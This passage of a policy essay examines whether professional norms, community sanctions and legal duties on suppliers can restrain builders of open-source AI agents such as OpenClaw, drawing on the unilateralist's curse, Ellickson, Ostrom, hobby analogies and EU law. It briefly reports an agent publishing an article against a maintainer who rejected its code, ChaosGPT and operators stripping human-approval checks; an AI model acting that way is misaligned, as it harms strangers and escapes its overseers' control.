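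Shambaugh's refusal shows that a volunteer project can enforce a rule about what it accepts, but he could not penalize the operator for what happened next. The public also disagreed about who had behaved badly. He estimated that about a quarter of online commenters sided with the agent, particularly when they had been linked to its article rather than his response. Concern for reputation can therefore fail to enforce a norm even when a breach is highly visible.

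Open-weight models make it even harder to identify a builder. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) observes that people can download these models anonymously and run them on their own hardware, where nobody else can monitor them. A builder who only wants to use a forbidden agent can therefore keep it private, although anyone who wants recognition will still have to publish.

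The second premise should therefore be that punishment needs a traceable person and somebody whose disapproval matters to that person. Employers, licences and venues provide both, but other things can too.

### Builders with jobs

Some builders do have employers. OpenClaw's founder works at OpenAI, and its foundation pays full-time staff. OpenClaw also reported in July 2026 that it was collaborating with more than 30 organisations. An engineer who writes code for a bank may apply the same habits of testing and access control to an agent they build in their spare time, and may worry about what colleagues would think of a reckless release.

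But builders carry over from their jobs only the norms that people at their workplace hold. An employer that sells agents is unlikely to discipline someone for building one, although it might object if the agent exposed customers' data. A strong norm against agent autonomy would therefore carry over less well than ordinary security practice.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" has a similar limit. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, it appeared with signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatures are good evidence of support for restraint among people who already have employers, but very little evidence of support among anyone else.

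The builders who ignore the norm may also be the ones its supporters most wanted to reach. Grace reports a similar worry about companies, that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful developers, so the reckless ones build the technology first. She thinks people dismiss slowing down too readily, but the worry applies to hobbyists too. If the conscientious ones leave a project, the people who remain will on average care less about the norm.

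### Forks

A builder can escape an open-source project's sanctions by forking it. Suppose OpenClaw's maintainers required every agent to ask its operator before messaging a stranger, and wrote that check into the code. If a contributor proposed removing it, the maintainers could refuse the change and block the contributor's account. But the contributor could copy the repository, delete the check and publish the result under another name, because the MIT licence permits this.

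A sacked employee normally leaves the company's code and customers behind. The blocked contributor loses much less, because they keep everything that hundreds of other people wrote. If they later regretted the fork and deleted it, anyone who had downloaded a copy could republish it. An operator who only wanted to remove the check from their own agent could edit their copy without publishing a fork, and the maintainers might never find out.

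A fork is still hard to sustain. It starts without the original's name, users and reviewers, and its developer must keep up with the original's security fixes. More than 16,000 proposed changes went into a single version of OpenClaw, so one person would struggle to keep pace, even with a coding agent's help. Maintainers may therefore keep most operators on the restrained version by running the better project. That would be a success for the norm, but an unrestrained version could still exist.

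### The chance of at least one breach

If each of n people independently breaks a norm with probability p, the chance that everyone complies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.001, so each person has a 99.9% chance of complying. In a group of ten, the chance that at least one person breaches the norm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, and it reaches 50% in a group of 693. OpenClaw reported at least 2,782 code contributors by August 2026. In a group that size, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁷⁸², or about 94%.

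The contributor count is just an example of a large group, and the probability is invented. OpenClaw contributors may be no more likely than anyone else to break a norm. But the calculation shows why a norm that works in a small profession can fail in a large, open one, even if nobody becomes less ethical.

It also shows how much restraint by employers would help. Suppose employers prevented any breach by nine-tenths of the 2,782 contributors, leaving 278 people. If each had a 0.1% chance of breaking the norm, the chance of at least one breach would fall to 24%. But if these were the less scrupulous tenth, with a 1% chance each, it would be back to 94%.

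Grace's later argument about the laboratories depends on far fewer people having to agree. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk, could not agree to pause and bring in the other people needed, including China's leader. Whatever the merits of that proposal, a handful of leaders can at least negotiate and work out how to check on one another, while thousands of contributors, many known only by usernames, can't.

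### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how a breach can happen even if everyone means well. The curse arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do good, because the most optimistic person then decides for the whole group.

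One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have brought rabbits, and only one person had to misjudge the risk, because the rabbits then multiplied on their own.

In the paper's model, an action has a true value V\*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates this value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. For a harmful action, that happens only when the error is larger than −V\*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then

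p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the chance that at least one person acts is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V\* is −1. One person has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%.

In the same model, a p of 0.001 corresponds to a V\* of about −3.1. Only someone who overestimated the value of such a bad action by more than three standard deviations would be tempted to take it. Among 2,782 people judging independently, there is still a 94% chance that at least one makes that mistake.

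This weakens the reply that builders may follow norms out of conviction. Someone can sincerely care about the common good and still release a dangerous agent because they think it will help people. In such a case, the lack of punishment may not be the main problem.

In the model, people could also reduce the problem without punishment by demanding more evidence of benefit before acting, because they know that the most optimistic person in a group is probably too optimistic. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for acting on an estimate of benefit rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Nobody has to communicate, but everyone has to recognise the situation and have some idea of how many others are in it.

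People can instead defer to a collective decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt recombinant DNA research, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. This is an impressive precedent for a professional norm, but asking specialists to pause temporarily is quite different from asking anyone with a laptop to refrain indefinitely.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. An agent posted online may reach operators without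 anything like a drug trial, so his example offers little reassurance here.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done enormous good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. This is a serious objection to treating every breach as a mistake, but it does not make breaches less likely, so people who want to prevent a particular kind of agent would still face the same odds.

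### Skill, imitation and cooperation

The simple calculation assumes that anyone willing to break the norm can do so. If only 50 of the 2,782 people could build the forbidden agent, and p were still 0.001, the chance of a breach would drop from 94% to about 5%.

There is some reason to expect such a drop for the worst harms. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents by non-state groups is zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, made a related argument in the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...* (2025), a post that criticises such scenarios for neglecting open models. He doubted that many groups wanted to build a devastating virus and lacked only the expertise, and said evidence of even ten such groups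 would make him much more concerned.

But people can run a copy of an agent they lack the skill to build. ChaosGPT's operator only had to give an existing autonomous agent a goal and switch on continuous mode. If one of the 50 skilled people publishes a forbidden agent, the other 2,732 can use it. Building may also become easier. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed to a small open model that had become competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of additional training. That achievement is narrow, but the number of capable builders is unlikely to stay fixed.

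People also imitate one another, which breaks the assumption of independence. In the extreme case, if all 2,782 copied one respected builder, the chance of any breach would be only 0.1%, but any breach would involve everyone. More plausibly, people hold back until somebody else goes first. Suppose the first breach raises everyone else's probability from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of that first breach is still 94%, but about 28 more people would then be expected to follow. Early disapproval could be valuable here even if it came too late to stop the first person.

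Some harms might require several willing people. If each of 2,782 people has a 0.001 chance of being willing, the chance that at least three are willing is about 53%, and the chance that at least five are is about 15%. These are upper limits on the chance of a conspiracy, because the people would also have to find and trust one another. Open-source work somewhat weakens the protection that comes from needing several willing people, since one person who breaks the norm can use components from contributors who never agreed to the project.

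### How much a leaky norm can do

Even without these complications, the chance of at least one breach is a poor measure of whether a norm works. Suppose that without a norm, each of the 2,782 people would have a 1% chance of releasing a forbidden agent. The expected number of releases would be about 28, and at least one would be practically certain. If a norm cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the expected number would fall to about three, but the chance of at least one would still be 94%. Someone who checked only whether anybody had broken the norm would probably see no difference, although the norm had prevented nine-tenths of the breaches.

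Whether preventing 25 out of 28 reckless agents is good enough depends on the harm each could do. It is a large benefit if each would harass a few people or empty a few bank accounts, but the remaining three are far too many if a single release could cause a catastrophe. The fourth premise is strongest in the catastrophic case, where it is a reason not to rely on a norm alone.

Grace suspects that people who worry about AI too often treat any pressure above zero as unlimited, so a rule that misses one dangerous project seems worthless. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. He is writing about AI development in general, and a delay matters only if people use the time well, but his argument doesn't require every hobbyist to comply.

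The four premises therefore make universal compliance unlikely in any large community of builders, but norms may still affect how many people build unrestrained agents, how soon they do it and how many others copy them. A ban meant to prevent any fully autonomous agent from existing fails once someone builds one, whereas a norm of asking for human approval can still protect people from every agent whose operator follows it.

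## The case that volunteer communities can enforce norms of their own

People can enforce norms among themselves even when they share no employer, licence or venue. In the early 1980s, ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, in rural northern California, settled almost all their disputes over stray cattle without going to court. Builders of open-source agents might be able to enforce their own norms too.

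### Neighbours who settle disputes without law

Ellickson (1986), a law professor, reported on the county in *Of Coase and Cattle*. He conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982, with landowners and with the officials, insurers and lawyers who dealt with them. The law divided the county into "closed range", where the owner of stray cattle had to pay for any damage they did, and "open range", which covered most of the countryside. In open range, the owner usually owed nothing unless the cattle had broken through a proper fence or the owner had driven them onto the land on purpose.

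He found nobody who fully understood these rules, and residents rarely relied on them. Nearly everyone thought owners were responsible for their animals on either kind of land. When cattle strayed, the neighbour telephoned the owner, who fetched them and apologised. Neighbours put up with minor damage, partly because their own animals might stray next. In most years nobody filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

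Residents dealt with repeat offenders in steps. They began with gossip, which usually worked because people valued their reputations. If it failed, they might herd the offender's cattle somewhere very inconvenient or threaten to shoot the animals, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle. The more serious steps were, in order, complaints to officials, informal claims for money, and lawsuits.

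All this depended on the neighbours dealing with each other over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expecting to go on doing so for years. When cattle belonging to a rancher named Frank Ellis ate several tons of Larry Brennan's hay, Ellis offered to replace it. Brennan declined, partly because he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him something.

The system could not control Ellis, so even in this famous example of order without law, people turned to the law for the hardest case. Ellis ignored gossip, so residents reported him to the directors of the county cattlemen's association, expecting a large rancher to care what other large ranchers thought, but he didn't. The association's president explained that Ellis had not been in the county "all that long", though he had lived there for a decade. A county supervisor then told Ellis he would support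 changing the area to closed range unless Ellis built three miles of fence.

Ellickson acknowledges that he interviewed only 28 landowners, did not choose them at random, and probably heard too much from cooperative people who had lived there a long time. But court records and insurance adjusters confirmed that lawsuits and claims were rare, so that finding is better supported than the residents' accounts of how neighbourly they were.

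A regular contributor to OpenClaw is somewhat like an established rancher, because they review other people's changes, ask for help in the chat and perhaps meet other users at events. A person who submits one change and never returns has even less reason than Ellis to care about gossip.

The difference shows up in the deterrence condition as the size of the sanction, s. Suppose a breach costs someone their place in a community, which is worth v to them each month. If d is the chance, each month, that they will still want that place a month later, the expected loss is

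s = v × d / (1 − d)

In an invented example, v is 2, the gain from a breach is 20, detection is certain and members have no scruples. For a committed member with d at 0.95, the loss is 2 × 19 = 38, which is enough to deter them. For a casual member with d at 0.5, the loss is only 2. An easy exit also weakens the sanction. If the committed member could get three-quarters of the benefits elsewhere, exclusion would lose them only 0.5 a month, and their total loss would drop to 9.5, so they would gain by breaking the norm.

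Even a close community may enforce norms that do little for outsiders. *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of Ellickson's later book, summarises its central thesis as the claim that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise the welfare of their own members. One of the book's examples is professors who photocopy each other's articles in breach of copyright, which benefits the professors whether or not publishers approve. OpenClaw users have a similar reason to punish someone who uploads a malicious skill, because it could damage their own computers. They have less reason to punish an operator whose agent harasses a stranger, as happened to the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh.

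### Membership, monitoring and graduated penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources such as forests and irrigation systems. *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture, describes laboratory experiments in which isolated and anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. Letting them talk reduced overuse, although standard game theory predicted that it would make no difference. This is encouraging for builders who have a busy chat server. But according to Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change* (2014), Ostrom also said in an interview that in some settings people "will grab like mad".

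*Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) summarises eight design principles that Ostrom drew from successful cases around the world. They include clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, monitoring, penalties that match the seriousness of the offence, and freedom for users to organise themselves without higher authorities overruling them.

Unlike grass in a shared pasture, the code of an agent framework such as OpenClaw doesn't run out as more people use it. But they can exhaust the maintainers' time and the public's patience with agents. If a few reckless operators lead websites to block all agents, careful operators lose out too, so they have some common interest in restraint.

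OpenClaw meets the membership condition only in part. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a community must define both the resource and who may use it. OpenClaw's maintainers are known, and they can see which accounts propose changes. The project has no list of the people who run the agent, however, and its licence lets anyone run it without asking. The boundary is therefore fairly clear around the official repository and the chat server, but almost absent around the agents themselves, which a norm about autonomy would need to govern.

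Monitoring has the same gap. Anyone can inspect a proposed change to the code or read a skill in the public directory. Careful review is a lot of work, but the project has full-time staff to help. But nobody else can see the settings on an operator's own computer, so others usually learn that a restraint is gone only if the agent does something conspicuous.

Ostrom also emphasised who does the monitoring. In her Nobel lecture, quoted by Mongabay, she said that resources in good condition have "users with long-term interest who invest in monitoring". OpenClaw's regular contributors fit this description when they protect the code they depend on. It is less clear why they would spend their free time investigating how strangers run their own copies.

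Graduated penalties are the easiest condition to meet. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) explains that other users, or officials accountable to them, impose penalties according to the seriousness and context of the offence. An open-source project can warn a contributor, refuse a change, suspend an account and eventually ban it. Starting with a warning makes sense because so many contributors are new and may not know the rules. But a warning works best when the person knows that a harsher penalty could follow, and a ban may not be much harsher for someone who can keep using the software.

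Another principle is that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. OpenClaw's users can make proposals, but Peter Steinberger makes the final decisions, and people whom agents contact or harm have no formal role. This could make the project's norms seem less legitimate to its users and protect everyone else less.

There is some evidence that such communities can work online. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) cites a study of Wikipedia which found that social norms the community developed over time uphold its governance. The same paper notes that researchers have applied the design principles to digital commons only to a limited extent. Wikipedia is also an easier case than agent building, where an operator who wants a less restrained agent only has to change their own copy. An editor who wants to change what millions of people read must do it on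 Wikipedia's own site, where other editors can see and reverse the change.

### Persuasion where the licence gives no control

Open-source projects rely on social pressure partly because they have given up legal control. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation argues that licences must not forbid even using software for torture, because such a ban could not be enforced. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." A licence that banned fully autonomous agents would not meet that definition.

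A community can still expect people not to use a freedom that the licence gives them. In *Two Bits*, the anthropologist Kelty (2008) describes how this issue arose at Connexions, a project that applied free-software methods to textbooks. The licence let anyone make a separate version of a textbook module without consulting its author, and the software let them do it by pressing a button. But if someone only wanted to correct a few spelling mistakes, it might be more sensible to send the corrections to the author. Similarly, a builder could have the legal right to remove an approval step from an agent, and other builders could still think less of them for doing it.

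Kelty also helped to write the first licences for Creative Commons, an organisation that lets authors choose which uses of their work to allow. When a licence could not settle a question, the organisation's staff would "punt to culture", Glenn Brown's phrase for leaving it to custom. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) applies the phrase to open-source developers who turn to persuasion because they lack legal or technical control. For example, the makers of a deepfake tool refused to help people use it for pornography.

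But Kelty is not sure that the culture people rely on always exists. He asks whether norms exist at all apart from the legal, technical and organisational practices around them. At Connexions, a biologist could legally rewrite a literary scholar's article about Darwin to reflect current evolutionary theory. The scholar might be delighted or outraged, because the two disciplines have different customs about reusing other people's work.

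Agent builders are at least as mixed. A security engineer may think it obvious that an agent should run in a sandbox, while someone who has never written code may not know what a sandbox is. *Policy or Community?* (2026), drawing on the work of Widder and colleagues, says that creators of open models form their norms through hands-on experience and leave accountability to copyleft licences, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms. If builders learn norms this way, a newcomer could release several agents before learning that anyone objects.

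### What a community can withhold

An open-source community has five main sanctions. An offender can often escape them by forking the project or opening a new anonymous account, but each method works better against some sanctions than others.

| Sanction | What the offender loses | Does a fork help them? | Does a new account help them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a change | A place for their code in the official version | Yes, they can add it to their own copy | Rarely, because reviewers can reject the same code again |
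| Refusing help | Advice and technical support | Only if the fork attracts its own experts | Yes, if they hide what they want the help for |
| Banning | Access to the repository, chat or directory | Partly, because they keep the code but lose the company | Yes, until somebody recognises them |
| Withdrawing maintainer rights | Authority over the official version | Partly, because they control only their own copy | No, because a new account has not earned that trust |
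| Damaging a reputation | Respect, collaborators and perhaps work | No, if they publish it under the same name | Yes, but they also give up any credit they had earned |

Refusing a change is the most common of these and probably the most useful for everyday safety. A maintainer who rejects a proposal to turn off human approval by default protects everyone who installs the official version and leaves the settings alone, even if the contributor who proposed it faces no penalty.

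When a community refuses to explain how to remove a safeguard, it hinders beginners more than experienced programmers. An experienced programmer can work it out by reading the code, whereas a first-time user may give up if nobody in the chat will help. Coding agents have weakened this sanction, because a beginner can ask a model instead. The model may also refuse, but that is the supplier's decision rather than the community's.

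The sanctions that hurt most take away something a person spent a long time earning. A maintainer who loses their rights can copy the code in an afternoon but might need years to regain other maintainers' trust. Reputation also matters outside the project. Widder and colleagues cite research showing that employers and job candidates treat open-source contributions as signs of technical skill. A contributor who hopes OpenClaw will lead to a job, as it did for Steinberger, would therefore risk a lot by becoming known for a reckless release, unless the employer wanted highly autonomous agents too.

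An anonymous account also offers only a limited escape from enforcement for builders who want credit. If they release a forbidden agent under a new name and it becomes popular, they cannot claim it without exposing themselves. But anonymity works well for someone who only wants to see what happens. Operators can avoid enforcement even more easily, since most of them never needed an account with the project.

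### Amateur rocketry

Hobbyists in other dangerous fields have dealt with similar problems, probably most successfully in rocketry. Organised model rocketry developed in the United States in the late 1950s, when teenagers inspired by the first satellites were injuring themselves with homemade propellant. The National Association of Rocketry, founded in 1957, promoted factory-made motors and a safety code. The code requires members to use only certified motors, launch electrically from a safe distance, fit a recovery system such as a parachute, and keep rockets away from aircraft.

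For more powerful rockets, a promise is not enough, and a flyer must also be certified by the association or its counterpart, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, by building a rocket and flying it successfully in front of qualified members. Higher levels of certification also require a written test, and the top level requires a design review. Dealers sell the larger motors only to certified flyers, as required by a national fire-safety standard that many states have written into law. At a club launch, a safety officer inspects each high-power rocket and can refuse to let it fly.

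To launch a large rocket, flyers also need clearance from the Federal Aviation Administration and a big empty field. The landowner will often want liability insurance, which the associations help to arrange. A reckless flyer could therefore lose access to motors, insurance and a launch site at once.

The evidence of compliance is suggestive but not very rigorous. The hobby's associations cite their own estimate of hundreds of millions of launches with few serious injuries, but this counts accidents rather than breaches of the code. Many of the rules also protect the person following them from injury, which gives people a reason to comply anyway. Still, the factory-made motor was a clever way to support a norm, because it made the safe choice easier than mixing propellant in a garage.

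### Amateur radio

Amateur radio depends more openly on the state. American operators must pass an exam and get a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). They must give their call sign at least every ten minutes during a conversation and at the end of it. They may not transmit messages for pay or, with a few exceptions, encode messages to hide their meaning. The rules also require "good amateur practice", which leaves much of the detail to custom.

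Volunteers run the licensing exams for amateur radio. Under a 2019 agreement between the FCC and the American Radio Relay League, the hobby's national association, trained volunteers also listen for breaches of the rules. They can send an operator a friendly notice, commend good conduct, or refer a serious case to the FCC, which can impose fines and revoke licences. In 2022 the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine for a licensed amateur, alleging that he had transmitted on frequencies used by crews fighting a wildfire in Idaho.

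The arrangement is close to what Ostrom recommends, with clear membership, monitoring by other users and penalties that start gently. Its results are harder to measure, because notices and fines show that monitors catch some offenders but not how many they miss. Deliberate interference has persisted on some frequencies for years, and people can also easily buy a cheap radio online without a licence.

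Radio has the advantage that transmissions are public, so other operators can hear them and, with the right equipment, find where they came from. An unlicensed operator may also struggle to find anyone willing to talk to them, which makes the hobby much less enjoyable. By contrast, an agent that sorts files on a private computer broadcasts nothing and works just as well even if every other hobbyist disapproves of it.

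### Do-it-yourself biology

People who practise biology outside universities and companies are the closest match to agent builders. Groups in Europe and North America drew up two short codes of ethics in 2011. The principles in both include safety, openness and peaceful use, but neither has any stated consequences for breaking it.

Community laboratories, such as the well-known Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010, have more practical influence. They typically train their members and restrict them to low-risk organisms, and they can withdraw access to the equipment. Some suppliers will not ship biological materials to a home address, and many large DNA synthesis companies screen their customers and the sequences they order. These checks began mostly as voluntary industry practice, and a customer can look for a company that does not apply them.

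In a survey that the Woodrow Wilson Center published in 2013, only 8% of do-it-yourself biologists worked exclusively at home. Most therefore had some contact with people who could notice what they were doing. But those who answered the survey were probably more sociable and law-abiding than those who ignored it. Sharing a laboratory also does not prove that anybody followed the code.

Some biohackers have conspicuously breached the spirit of the codes. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, whose company sells gene-editing kits, injected himself in front of an audience with DNA meant to edit his muscle cells. The following year Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotechnology company, publicly injected himself with an untested herpes treatment. Other biologists criticised the stunts, but too late to prevent them, and Zayner later expressed regret about his. Neither man needed permission from a community laboratory.

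Nobody has publicly traced a serious outbreak to a community laboratory, but that is weak evidence that the codes work, because dangerous biology is difficult and most hobbyists have no wish to attempt it. Running a dangerous agent requires far less skill, since the operator can download one that already works.

### What is scarce for an agent builder

Norms in these hobbies seem strongest where members need something that the community, or someone working with it, can refuse to provide. Rocket flyers need motors and launch sites, and radio operators need a licence and people to talk to. Biologists need equipment and materials, but those who can get them privately have much less to fear from other biologists. Even the ranchers of Shasta County fit this pattern, since they needed their neighbours' help and could not easily leave their land.

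This explanation is plausible, but three hobbies and a cattle dispute cannot establish it. The law supports the same norms that scarcity does. Fire codes restrict rocket motors and the FCC can fine radio operators, so it is hard to know how well either community would enforce its norms without the law. The hobbies also differ in how dangerous they are, how many people want to misbehave and how long they have had to develop customs. Wikipedia's example suggests that a community can achieve a lot with little help from the state, but Wikipedia also controls something scarce, a site that millions of people read.

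OpenClaw's maintainers cannot ration its code the way a dealer can ration rocket motors, and most operators already own a suitable computer. The community does control the project's name, its maintainers' attention, listings in the skills directory and access to other users. These matter much more to a builder who wants thousands of people to install their work than to one who wants a single agent to run overnight on a spare laptop.

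A community could make its scarce goods more valuable. OpenClaw, for instance, could feature tested skills prominently in its directory and make the restrained version of the agent the easiest to install, much as factory-made motors made rocketry safer and more convenient. Most people keep default settings, so this might prevent much harm without punishing anyone. But a fork could copy the convenient parts and leave out the restraint, and a determined operator could change the settings.

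A capable model is the scarcest thing an agent needs. Most builders get one from a company, so other hobbyists cannot withhold it.

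## The case for placing duties on suppliers, platforms and project stewards

The companies that supply models can withhold them from builders. Almost all builders rely on a fairly small number of identifiable organisations that have lawyers. Legal duties on those organisations could restrain builders who don't care what other builders think.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed this strategy in 1986. He called such organisations gatekeepers because they can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He argued that the law should rely on gatekeepers when ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeepers have too little reason to act without a legal duty. They must also be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer must not be able to find another gatekeeper more willing to cooperate. Ordinary penalties fail against an anonymous builder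 with little to lose. Whether that builder could find a willing supplier elsewhere depends on what the agent needs.

Professional norms could still matter a lot under this arrangement. If engineers at a model company agreed that nobody should run agents unattended, and the company enforced that rule on its customers, the norm would affect hobbyists who had never heard of it. A legal duty would make the rule less dependent on the company's goodwill.

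### What one agent depends on

Suppose a hobbyist runs an OpenClaw agent on a rented server and wants it to message strangers all night without asking for approval.

The agent first needs a model. A company that rents one out could forbid unattended use in its terms, train the model to refuse certain tasks, or close the hobbyist's account. The company also sees every request the agent sends, so it has a better view of the agent's conduct than anyone else in the chain. But the hobbyist could switch to a rival or run an open-weight model without an account.

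GitHub, one of four companies that OpenClaw thanks for providing its infrastructure, could remove a code repository or suspend its owner. But anyone who has already copied the repository can upload it to another code host or their own server, so removal would be a much bigger obstacle for newcomers than for existing operators.

The hobbyist may also use a registry, which distributes finished software packages or skills. A registry could delist a dangerous package, scan uploads or require publishers to prove who they are. The hobbyist could bypass the registry by installing the software from its source code. Skills are even easier to share without a registry because they are mostly text.

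The agent then needs a way to reach people. Telegram or WhatsApp could limit how many messages an automated account sends, or ban the account. A hobbyist who only wants to talk to their own agent can easily switch to another chat service. But strangers won't switch with them, so a chat service has real power over agents that bother its users.

Finally, the company that rents out the server could shut it down, but the hobbyist could rent another or use an old laptop at home. A laptop is enough to run the framework, though a capable open-weight model may need much more expensive hardware.

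The agent stops if any one of these needs goes unmet, which seems to give suppliers a lot of control. But to leave a need unmet, every available supplier has to refuse. If there are m substitutes and each refuses with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is

rᵐ

If ten model companies each have a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a law raised each company's chance to 99%, the chance that all ten refuse would be about 90%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, although they often react to the same scandals. It still shows why a legal duty on all suppliers could achieve far more than a few companies acting alone. Such a duty would be limited, however, because an operator who already has a suitable model on their own machine needs nobody's agreement.

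A refusal can also work when the builder can still make the agent with a worse model. In the earlier invented example, the anonymous builder's expected penalty and reluctance came to only 6, against a gain of 20. If the worse model cut that gain to 5, releasing the agent would no longer be worthwhile, and nobody would need to identify the builder.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source systems, but with large exceptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes the exemption in Article 2(12). It covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems or as systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation. Article 50 sets transparency requirements,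 including that providers design systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the open-source exemption "surprisingly limited". For agents, Article 50 is probably the most important exception. An agent that only sorts its operator's files may stay exempt, but one that emails strangers probably won't. European law therefore already contains a version of the disclosure norm that can apply to open-source agents.

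The Act does much less to require human approval. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively, but an ordinary personal agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, however autonomous it is. An amendment has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory text, makers of open models are exempt from some transparency requirements unless the model presents a systemic risk. In that case, the maker must assess and reduce the risk even if the model is open. This is about as close as the Act comes to making model suppliers responsible for what agents might do.

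### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a closer match for agent frameworks, because it covers software that people install and connect to a network. It applies only to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free software, for example if the supplier uses it to sell something else.

Most of the regulation applies from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer will then have to assess its product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and choose secure default settings. It must also handle new vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. These requirements could encourage manufacturers to isolate agents, since an agent with unrestricted access to its operator's computer is hard to defend as secure by default, but they don't require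 an agent to wait for human approval.

The regulation places lighter duties on an "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that isn't the manufacturer but systematically supports open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. OpenClaw's foundation seems to fit this definition, because it pays people to maintain the code and companies such as Microsoft build products on it. A volunteer who maintains a project alone can't be a steward, because the definition excludes individuals.

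Stewards must write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some security problems. Under the reporting rules, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe security incident, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

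These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before manufacturers' other obligations. They seem to start later for stewards. Article 24 extends the duties to stewards, and Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, published by a Nordic law firm, gives the article's starting date as 11 December 2027. The regulation's timetable supports that date, because it does not list Article 24 among the provisions that apply early. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, says that "all entities" must now report, which seems too broad. Even once Article 24 applies, a steward must report an exploited vulnerability only to the extent that it is involved in developing the software.

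Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the regulation, but a provision quoted in OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* lets them order it to correct the breach. This sanction is weak on paper, but a foundation that depends on donors and corporate partners has good reason to avoid a public order.

Most of an agent's supply chain falls outside the regulation. Hosting code in an open repository or package registry does not by itself make the host responsible for it. The rules also exclude cloud services that the product's manufacturer is not responsible for designing, so they usually do not cover a model that an agent rents from another company. European law has put most of its security duties on whoever sells an agent, rather than on the suppliers that could withhold what the agent needs.

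### The new Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act sets requirements that apply before any harm occurs, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation afterwards. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

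It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. As inno3's *Open source and AI three European regulations three logics one ecosystem* points out, all three European laws can cover software that costs nothing if its supply is part of a commercial activity. If a company builds non-commercial code into a product and a defect in that code causes damage, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the volunteers who wrote the code.

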